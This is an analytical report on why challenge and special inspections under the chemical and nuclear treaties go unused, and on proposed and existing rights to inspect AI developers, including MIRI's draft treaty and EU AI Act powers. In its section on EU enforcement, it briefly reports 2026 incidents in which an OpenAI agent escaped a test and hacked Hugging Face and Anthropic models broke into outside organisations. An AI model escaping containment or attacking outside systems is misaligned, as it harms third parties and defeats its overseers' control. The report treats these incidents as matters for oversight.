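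States have long disagreed about whether the treaty requires consultation before a challenge inspection. Even on China's strict reading, which does require it, an accuser whose questions went unanswered could then have requested an inspection, but none did.

Britain's restraint is the most striking, because in 2000 it had wanted challenge inspections to become more routine. One practical reason for holding back was that Britain would have needed extraordinarily precise information about where Russia had made or stored the agent, as a post on Arms Control Law pointed out two weeks after the Salisbury attack. If a laboratory had recently made a small batch, there might be no obvious site to name. The most useful evidence was also in Salisbury, where Britain could collect it without anyone's permission. But a technical assistance visit could establish only what the poison was. British officials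 also hinted that Russia had never declared part of its chemical weapons programme, which was a matter for inspectors in Russia. Trapp notes that Britain never formally raised this at the OPCW as a violation.

In Ukraine the main allegation concerns tear gas. Reports in 2023 described Russian forces dropping tear gas grenades from drones, and such reports became much more frequent after December 2023. Ukraine sent the OPCW detailed reports and asked for assistance and investigations. Russia has made its own accusations against Ukraine. The treaty lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare, so a challenge inspection of a Russian depot could find thousands of grenades without proving a violation. As in Salisbury, the better evidence is at the place where the weapon was used.

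Russia's influence at the OPCW does not easily explain the lack of a request in this case. Other Eastern European members refused to endorse Russia for a seat on the Executive Council, largely because of the war, and it lost the resulting election while Ukraine won a seat. Russia had too little support to win a seat, so it was in no position to gather the 31 votes needed to block an inspection.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

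Assad's government collapsed in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW in, giving it a rare chance to check the old accusation that Syria had hidden chemical weapons. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) puts the number at more than 70. It also lists ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had linked to earlier attacks. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reported that some of the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026).

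The work is far from finished. Information gathered since 2024 points to more than 100 sites that may have belonged to the programme, in addition to the 26 already known (Sampson, 2026, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*). The OPCW's Director-General told members in November that the organisation had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*). By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*).

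The governments that doubted Syria's declaration were therefore right, unlike those that had accused Iraq before 2003. If a challenge inspection had found nothing, any claim that this cleared Syria would have been false. At the Security Council in June 2026, Britain called the finds further proof of Assad's attempt to deceive, and France said they were only beginning to reveal the hidden programme. Russia's delegate said that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). Moscow would probably have responded in much the same way to any finding against Assad while he was in power.

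The way inspectors eventually found Syria's weapons suggests that a challenge inspection in, say, 2018 would probably have missed them. The new Syrian government wanted the inspectors to succeed, gave them tens of thousands of pages of documents and took them to the sites. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 OPCW visits, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Even so, the big discovery came about 17 months after Assad fell. A challenge inspection covers a single site for 84 hours, and the host may try hard to obstruct it. If 10 of the 126 known or possible sites had held munitions in 2018, a state that picked one at random would have had an 8 percent chance of choosing correctly, and Syria could have moved the munitions during the five days' notice.

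Accusers would not have picked sites at random. The three targets of the April 2018 strikes are the best public evidence of where Western governments thought the programme was, but even a flawless inspection of at least one of them, Barzah, would have missed the bombs found in 2026. Barzah is on the outskirts of Damascus, and Abdulghany places the finds in the northern coastal and central regions.

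### Patrons or substitutes?

Russia's protection of Syria explains what happened to the findings, but it is a less persuasive explanation for why no state requested a challenge inspection. Russia ended an investigation that had started to blame Syria, and it helped to prevent serious punishment. It couldn't have stopped a challenge inspection, only made one less useful by blocking any action meant to follow. But this was equally true of every other investigation in Syria, and Western governments kept pushing for those. They created the Investigation and Identification Team in 2018, a few months after Russia had shown that it would use its veto to protect Syria from such a body. Evidently they thought a finding was worth having even if the Security Council would never act on it.

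A rival explanation is that the substitutes made a challenge inspection unnecessary, and for the attacks themselves this is largely correct. Investigators needed to know what had hit a town and who had fired it, and they could learn this from victims, craters, fragments and witnesses. Searching a distant depot would often have added little. The same is true of Salisbury, where investigators could find the poison on the door.

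The substitutes for a challenge inspection were not good enough for Syria's hidden weapons. The Declaration Assessment Team spent a decade on the question a challenge inspection is meant to answer, whether a member is hiding something at an undeclared site. The team visited former weapons sites and took some samples, but it depended on Syrian cooperation and never confirmed the declaration. Members knew this, yet they used neither of the two stronger rights they had, the treaty's and the special one from 2013. A large part of the reason is probably that it was hard to name the right site, since both rights required them to name one and the 2026 finds show how many candidates there were.

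The substitutes may also have made it easier for states not to request a challenge inspection. Once the Director-General had teams in the field, a government that wanted something done about Syria could support and fund them without making an accusation in its own name, choosing a site to inspect or answering for an inspection that found nothing.

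## Why has the nuclear inspectorate, which needs no accuser, also held back?

The IAEA has been able to demand special inspections on its own authority since the 1970s, but it is publicly known to have used this power only twice. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, and North Korea refused one in 1993. If governments leave challenge inspections unused mainly because they are reluctant to accuse one another, the IAEA should have used its power fairly often.

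### What the agency can demand

A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covering all its peaceful nuclear material. These agreements follow a common model. Article 73 of North Korea's, reprinted in *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), allows a special inspection if the agency considers its information "not adequate" to do its job. The agency doesn't have to allege a violation. It can ask for extra visits, access to places and records that routine inspectors cannot see, or both.

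The agreement is much weaker on what happens next. The agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency can enter additional places only "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can find that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of material to weapons, and report this to the UN Security Council. No agreement fixes a notice period, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

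So a refusal has opposite effects under the two treaties. A CWC challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. At the IAEA, a host's refusal stops the inspection for the time being, and the host comes under formal pressure only after other governments vote. The agency can start the process without an accuser, but it needs the support of a majority of states if the host refuses.

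Those states were wary from the start. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, asked the Board to confirm that special inspections could reach undeclared sites. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that in February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right but added that it expected such inspections "only" on "rare occasions". The Board may have meant that violations would be rare, or that even a suspected violation should lead to a special inspection only as a last resort. Its decision also did not mention intelligence from member states, which Blix wanted to use, and Germany and Belgium complained about the omission. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1997), some states thought inspectors should check declarations and not go on "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material.

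Special inspections had required strong evidence before that, too. At least one government suspected the Iraqi site of Tarmiya, a uranium enrichment plant, before the 1991 Gulf War. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much with the tip had it come a year earlier, because a special inspection would have needed far stronger evidence.

### Romania asks to be inspected

On 29 April 1992 Romania's new government asked the agency for a special inspection of its own country. The government had discovered that under the communist regime, which fell in 1989, scientists had secretly experimented with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors confirmed that the experiments took place in December 1985 and yielded about 100 milligrams of plutonium.

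Blix reported this to the Board on 17 June as a case of non-compliance. The Board said it was satisfied with Romania's corrective action and thanked the government for coming forward. The agency's statute still required the Board to report the non-compliance to the Security Council, but it did so "for information purposes", according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1992). The whole case took about ten weeks.

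Romania's government had good reason to cooperate because it was exposing its predecessor's violation, as Syria's new authorities later did with Assad's chemical weapons. The case shows that a special inspection need not be an insult and that a finding of non-compliance need not lead to punishment. But it offers little evidence of what happens when a government has something to lose.

### North Korea refuses

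North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, the government said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it extracted less than 100 grams from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon complex. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the process, and the two did not match. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The samples also suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. But inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

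Waste was the best way to find out. Plutonium is easy to hide because a few kilograms are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, according to Blix in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). American satellite pictures showed two likely waste sites at Yongbyon. Agency officials had visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building with some military equipment inside. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now hid. At the other site, somebody had covered the ground with earth that autumn, erased the road and planted trees.

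Before seeking a special inspection, Blix asked North Korea's atomic energy minister in late November 1992 for an informal visit to both sites, with sampling, because he thought this would be more acceptable and "less dramatic". The minister did not refuse outright, but no invitation came. In January the agency signalled that it might use its formal powers, and sent two more missions. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. It also objected that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had first raised the doubts, so it could not ignore the pictures.

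On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested the special inspection. He showed the Board the satellite pictures in a closed session, and its members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. On 25 February the Board, without a vote, called on North Korea to grant access within a month. North Korea first cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise as a reason not to receive inspectors. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and four days later it accused some agency officials of joining a plot by a hostile power. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, 51 days after Blix's request.

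According to an IAEA fact sheet, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993 and again in March 1994. In between, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty, but it let inspectors do little more than maintain their monitoring equipment. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor, destroying the evidence of how long the fuel had been there. The agency needed that evidence to work out how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The Board cut off all technical assistance except medical aid, and North Korea quit the agency three days later.

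Former President Jimmy Carter's visit that June opened the way to a deal with the United States in October 1994, the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them eventually. The United States promised to arrange for new reactors of a different type, with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. The agency could monitor the freeze, but North Korea did not have to come into full compliance until key parts of the new reactors were ready for delivery. In 2002, people still expected that to happen in 2005. The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the main questions. The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

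North Korea therefore did lose something by refusing, though much less than the United States offered it. The bargain was defensible for the United States, because the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which a special inspection could not have done. It served the agency less well, because the agency's most powerful member state had agreed to postpone an inspection that the Board had called essential and urgent.

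### The reactor Israel bombed

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. American intelligence later said the building had been a reactor, built with North Korean help and designed to make plutonium for weapons. Syria denied this, bulldozed the ruins and built something else on the site.

At first, caution was reasonable. Simpson (2008), in *IAEA special inspections after Israel’s raid on Syria*, noted that the agency had only press reports and disputed satellite images, so an inspection might find nothing and damage its credibility. Syria could also have taken any disagreement to the Board, whose members were often sensitive about the use of intelligence from other governments. She thought that a request rejected by the Board would hurt the agency more than not asking.

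Simpson also recalled that when the agency's members tried to punish Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States suspended its participation and funding for five months. Blix reportedly said the suspension could cripple the agency if it continued. A Board fight over another Israeli raid could have cost the agency American funding again.

The argument that the evidence was weak soon lost much of its force. Syria let inspectors visit Dair Alzour once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium of a kind Syria had not declared. Syria then refused a second visit and access to three other suspect sites. In February 2009, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt called this a textbook case for a special inspection in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*. They stressed that the agency had so far asked for access only as a favour, which a state can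 decline without breaking any rule. If Syria refused a special inspection, the Board could find it in non-compliance without first proving what the building had been. They suggested telling Syria that it would face no sanctions if it then cooperated, even if the building turned out to have been a reactor.

Gregory Schulte, who had just stepped down as American ambassador to the IAEA, made much the same case in the Washington Institute's *Breaking Stalemates on Iran and Syria at the IAEA* (2009). He blamed the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, for acting as a diplomat when his job was verification. ElBaradei had said that countries, like people, "are innocent until proven guilty". Acton and colleagues replied that a state can halt an IAEA investigation by declining to take part, which a suspect cannot do to a police investigation.

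ElBaradei's successor took office in December 2009, but the agency still did not ask for a special inspection in Syria. Olli Heinonen, who had recently stepped down as the agency's head of safeguards, urged one in November 2010 in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*. Days earlier his successor, Herman Nackaerts, had called special inspections "a normal tool that we should be able to use more frequently". Nackaerts said the threshold had become very high, and that the agency should not need a major case of non-compliance before considering one. The Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010), which reported his remarks, also said that diplomats expected the agency to hold back over Syria. They thought Damascus would refuse, and nobody wanted another escalation while tension with Iran was rising. Iran's programme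 was also still running, whereas Syria's reactor had already been destroyed.

In May 2011 the agency concluded from the evidence it already had that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, which took no action. Fewer than half of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, but abstentions do not count against a resolution. Simpson's worry that the Board would not support the agency may have been too pessimistic by then, although Assad's violence against protesters that spring had probably lost him some votes.

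### Iran after the 2025 strikes

The dispute with Iran was at first about undeclared sites and later about declared ones. Inspectors found traces of uranium at several places that Iran had never declared, and for more than six years Iran failed to explain them credibly, but the agency never invoked a special inspection. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?* (2013) reported talk that Washington might lobby the Board for one at Parchin, where the agency suspected that Iran had tested explosive triggers for a nuclear weapon. Schulte complained that the agency also neglected a power it gained in 2006, when the Security Council obliged Iran to give whatever access the agency requested to settle open questions. ElBaradei preferred to make voluntary "transparency requests".

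The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States joined later that month. The attacks led to a complete suspension of inspections, Director General Rafael Grossi said in a September statement from the IAEA (2025), just after signing an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, he told the Board in another statement from the IAEA (2025), but Iran has not let them into the bombed ones.

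Even the partial access did not last. The United States and Israel struck again on 28 February 2026. Iran let inspectors into none of its nuclear facilities in the reporting period before the Board's September meeting, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The Board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for 15 months in the hope of cooperation, but on 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report it (Xinhua 2026, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*). Three days later inspectors began a visit to the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged. It was the only facility they inspected that quarter, Grossi told the Board in November (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear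 sites*).

The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not done so since June 2025. The agency also does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Iran told the agency about the plant just before the first strikes, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started.

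The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and insisted that the agency keep what it learned confidential. The fear that inspectors will help an enemy choose its targets is old, but it is harder to dismiss when the enemy has recently bombed the sites. That fear doesn't release Iran from its obligations, though, and the non-compliance finding came before the bombing.

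There is no public sign that the agency or the Board considered a special inspection after the strikes. The four governments' statement does not mention one, and in November the agency was encouraging Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". For most of the sites, demanding a special inspection would have added little, because such inspections give inspectors access beyond the ordinary, and Iran was refusing even the ordinary access it already owed. The new plant at Isfahan was a better candidate for a special inspection, because the agency could at least have demanded information about the plant's location.

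### Did North Korea teach the agency not to ask?

Acton and colleagues write that the 1993 crisis left the agency hesitant to demand special inspections elsewhere, even where a state "certainly deserved" one. Their view carries some weight because one of them, Goldschmidt, had been the agency's head of safeguards. It also fits Nackaerts's remark that the tool had "become" very difficult to use. But the reluctance cannot have begun with North Korea's refusal. A year earlier, the Board had already said that special inspections should be limited to "rare occasions", and Blix was looking for something less dramatic before North Korea refused. The refusal probably strengthened an existing reluctance.

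It also showed the agency how much access it could lose after a refusal. Six inspection teams visited North Korea between May 1992 and early February 1993, but within five weeks of the formal request the country was admitting none. A government whose request for a CWC challenge inspection is refused still has its satellites and intercepts, but an inspectorate depends on the host for nearly everything it learns on the ground. Demanding to see one disputed building can therefore endanger its access to all the declared ones. This risk would be a reason for caution even if the Security Council punished every refusal. It probably mattered before 2025 in Iran, where an ultimatum over Parchin could have endangered regular inspections of the enrichment plants.

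Another explanation is that the agency seldom needed the power. Heinonen says it could have invoked special inspections in South Korea and Libya, which had both failed to report nuclear activities, but both then gave inspectors all the access they wanted. Complementary access, which needs no suspicion, has since made it easier to follow up questions in states that accept the Additional Protocol. This explanation fits the cases that ended quietly, perhaps including many that outsiders never heard of. It doesn't fit Syria, which had not accepted the Protocol and stopped cooperating after a single visit. Special inspections were meant for unwilling states like this, where the substitutes don't work.

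Fear of refusal is therefore the better explanation for Syria, but it is less clear that the fear was justified. Acton and colleagues warned that a power nobody uses becomes unusable, and thought a refusal would at least have given the Board clear grounds to act. The dates support the second point. The Board reached a finding against North Korea 51 days after the formal request, but took three years after the inspectors' only visit to reach one against Syria. A special inspection thus seems to be a quick way to establish that a state won't cooperate. But neither finding persuaded the state to let inspectors in, so special inspections seem to do little to secure cooperation.

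Special inspections also still looked like accusations, even though no state had to request them. The pictures of Yongbyon came from the United States, and North Korea treated the agency as an American instrument. Special inspections had also become so rare that a request for one sounded like a finding of guilt, as a request for a challenge inspection would. Nackaerts's remedy was to use them for smaller matters. Romania had invited one over 100 milligrams of plutonium, but no other government is known to have done the same.

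## What rights to inspect AI developers and data centres exist or have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no treaty known to be in force gives one state the right to inspect another's AI laboratories or data centres. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) could in principle take place at a data centre, since no site is exempt, but the inspectors would be looking for signs of chemical weapons. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI relies on national oversight bodies and reports from its members. Outside treaties, the European Union can demand access to AI models that companies offer in Europe, and some companies let outsiders examine their models by agreement.

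The United States and China, where companies develop most of the leading models, have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to allow inspections. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they decided in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which also include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits but no inspections. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side explained how this would work. A government can use the incident channel to ask a question, much as CWC members can under Article IX, but it has no right to send inspectors if the answer is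 evasive.

### Routine monitoring in a treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has published one of the most detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The agreement would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones.

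To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are, so nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40 percent of that speed, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold, above which a run needs approval, and about five years to reach the upper one, above which runs are banned.

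Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, so most inspections under the agreement would be routine and would not require any suspicion. Challenge inspections would help find chips that a state had not declared, as would intelligence gathering, supply-chain records, monitoring of electricity use and whistleblowers. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which needs far fewer chips. Governments would check compliance with that restriction by interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

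They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement and warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### How a challenge inspection would start

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty article that sets out a procedure for challenge inspections. A new international agency, the ISIA, could inspect a suspected site "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Any party to the treaty could request an inspection, and the agency's analysts could bring a case to its Executive Council. The Council could ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter.

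The draft would require a majority of the Council to approve an inspection, whereas a CWC inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. On a council of 41, a CWC request survives if 11 members don't vote against it, while the draft would require 21 to vote in favour, so an abstention would help the accused instead of the accuser.

The majority rule would screen out some dishonest accusations. Only two of the Security Council's 15 members supported Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories in 2022, so it would have failed under the draft's rule too. A request to inspect Syria in July 2020 would probably have passed, since 29 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Council had just voted to condemn Syria. But those members had an investigation team's findings, and an accuser with only an intercepted telephone call might find it much harder to get a majority.

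The draft article's majority rule would work badly on a very small council. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be the first members of the Executive Council that governs their agreement. If the rule applied to that council, both members would have to approve an inspection, so each could block any inspection of its own sites. Unlike the CWC, the article doesn't stop an accused member from voting. With three members, two could send inspectors to the third, and Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow. They also give special weight to what the United States and China can find out for themselves, so neither would depend entirely on a vote.

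Once the Council had approved an inspection, the inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to five days' notice under the CWC in the Chamberlain scenario. In the meantime, officials from the agency or a member state could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. CWC inspectors have no right to search people, which would be a serious gap at a site where someone might carry the evidence out on a disk.

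The inspected state could still influence who came, because both it and the party that called for the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved names to save time. The article doesn't specify what would happen if a state approved nobody. It also caps inspections in any one party's territory at 20 a year, although the Council could change that limit by majority vote.

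The article doesn't define "credible information", but it includes measures meant to make such information easier to get. Governments would have to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection. Contracts that forbade whistleblowers to speak to the agency would be void. The Chamberlain worker who talked to an American paediatrician might have gone straight to an agency like this. A government with a secret source could also pass its information to the agency's analysts and let them raise the matter, as states can at the IAEA. If it made a formal request instead, the accused state would probably learn which government had made it, because the two states would have to agree on the inspectors.

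A state would have no right to refuse access, but it might refuse anyway. Scher and colleagues propose that members respond to violations with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, members could take other action to disrupt the forbidden AI development.

### Studies of how states could check each other

Other researchers have worked more on whether verification is feasible than on who should be able to demand it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative with contributors from about 20 institutions, examines how states could verify several possible agreements. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, who wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification, and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. These use security features built into chips, monitoring devices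 attached to chips, and information from people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

By late 2026, Chinese and Western researchers had jointly written *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses verification based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research and testing. None of these three works is a draft treaty, so a government that wanted an inspection right would still have to negotiate who could use it and when.

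### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office, has the strongest existing inspection right. Its powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). They apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based (text of the Act, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

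Article 91 lets the Office require a company to hand over documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists two grounds for an evaluation. The Office may check whether a company is complying with the Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate a risk that one of the most advanced models could pose across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The second ground doesn't require a suspected violation, and in this respect it resembles the IAEA's complementary access.

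The Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, but the board cannot block the evaluation. The request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out what "access" means. Evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. They can inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with the model, and their access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. If necessary to keep the evaluation confidential, the Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record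 what the evaluators did, which would make it harder for the company to learn which tests its model had faced.

Companies can't choose their evaluators, but they have some protection. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they had a contract with the company or any other provider in the previous 12 months. A company can object that an expert isn't independent, and the Commission decides whether the objection is justified. MIRI's draft would give an inspected state a stronger safeguard, because the state could reject an inspector before the inspection began.

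On paper, these evaluators could see far more of an AI model than CWC inspectors are likely to see of a chemical plant under managed access. But Article 92 grants access through "technical means and tools", and neither it nor the regulation's rules on evaluations mention unannounced visits to a company's premises. An evaluation under Article 92 is therefore a good way to examine a known model but a poor way to find a secret one. The Commission does make unannounced visits under other laws. In December 2025, its officials spent up to four days inspecting the online retailer Temu in Ireland without notice, as part of an investigation into foreign subsidies, according to Sorainen (2026).

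### Has the Commission used these powers?

The AI Office had reason to use its powers almost as soon as it got them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In a report carried by Euronext, officials said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public.

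The AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step, reserving its formal powers for cases where these fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler says the Office's approach until then had been very cooperative.

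OpenAI and Anthropic both received such requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission.

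The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December. But four months is too short to call the power unused, especially since the Office is expected under the Act to try Article 91 first when checking compliance. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also threatened stronger measures, saying it was "high time" for AI providers to get their advanced models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

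A shortage of staff may slow the Office more than politics does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations.

The AI Act may also exclude the incidents that prompted the requests. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models misbehaved during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Office could examine a model that Europeans can buy but not necessarily a stronger one that a company is still testing. MIRI's agreement would cover that earlier stage, because its limits apply to training.

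Access might not be enough, even where the Act applies. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She wants a public classification of these decisions so that outsiders can compare them. She also mentions a proposal by Hungary to put EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories, much like the American inspectors stationed at Votkinsk.

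### Audits and tests by consent

The American arrangement depends on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

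In early December the government's AI task force met the six companies and set a deadline for them to hire external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline is 31 December, and standards for the companies' internal controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These audits therefore have no track record yet.

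An auditor hired this way can begin work without evidence of wrongdoing, and an audit doesn't imply an accusation. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Under a voluntary accord, the company can presumably also limit what the auditor sees or end the arrangement.

Governments have also tested models before release with the developers' consent. In late 2024, for example, the British and American AI safety institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Governments have used this voluntary access, but a company can grant it to one government and withhold it from another. Before the EU's powers took effect, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, which had raised cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic also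 declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP. It did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Agence Europe reports. Regnier said at the time that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

| Right | Who starts it | What they need | What examiners can reach | Who can stop it | Status in December 2026 |
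|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection in the draft treaty article | Any party, or the agency's analysts | "Credible information" and a majority of the Council | A suspected site, within 24 hours | The Council, by not approving it | Proposal |
| Routine monitoring in MIRI's agreement | The coalition's inspectors | No suspicion | Facilities with more than 16 H100s or the equivalent | A state that stays outside the agreement | Proposal |
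| Evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | Insufficient information, or a possible risk across the EU | The model, its code and weights, and the infrastructure hosting it | Nobody outright, but a company can refuse and risk a fine | In force since 2 August, with no announced use |
| Audit under the White House accord | The company | Nothing | Probably whatever the company allows | The company | Auditors due by 31 December |
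| Government testing by agreement | The government and the company together | The company's consent | Usually the model | Either side | Used since at least 2024 |

### Why power over a company is not power over a state

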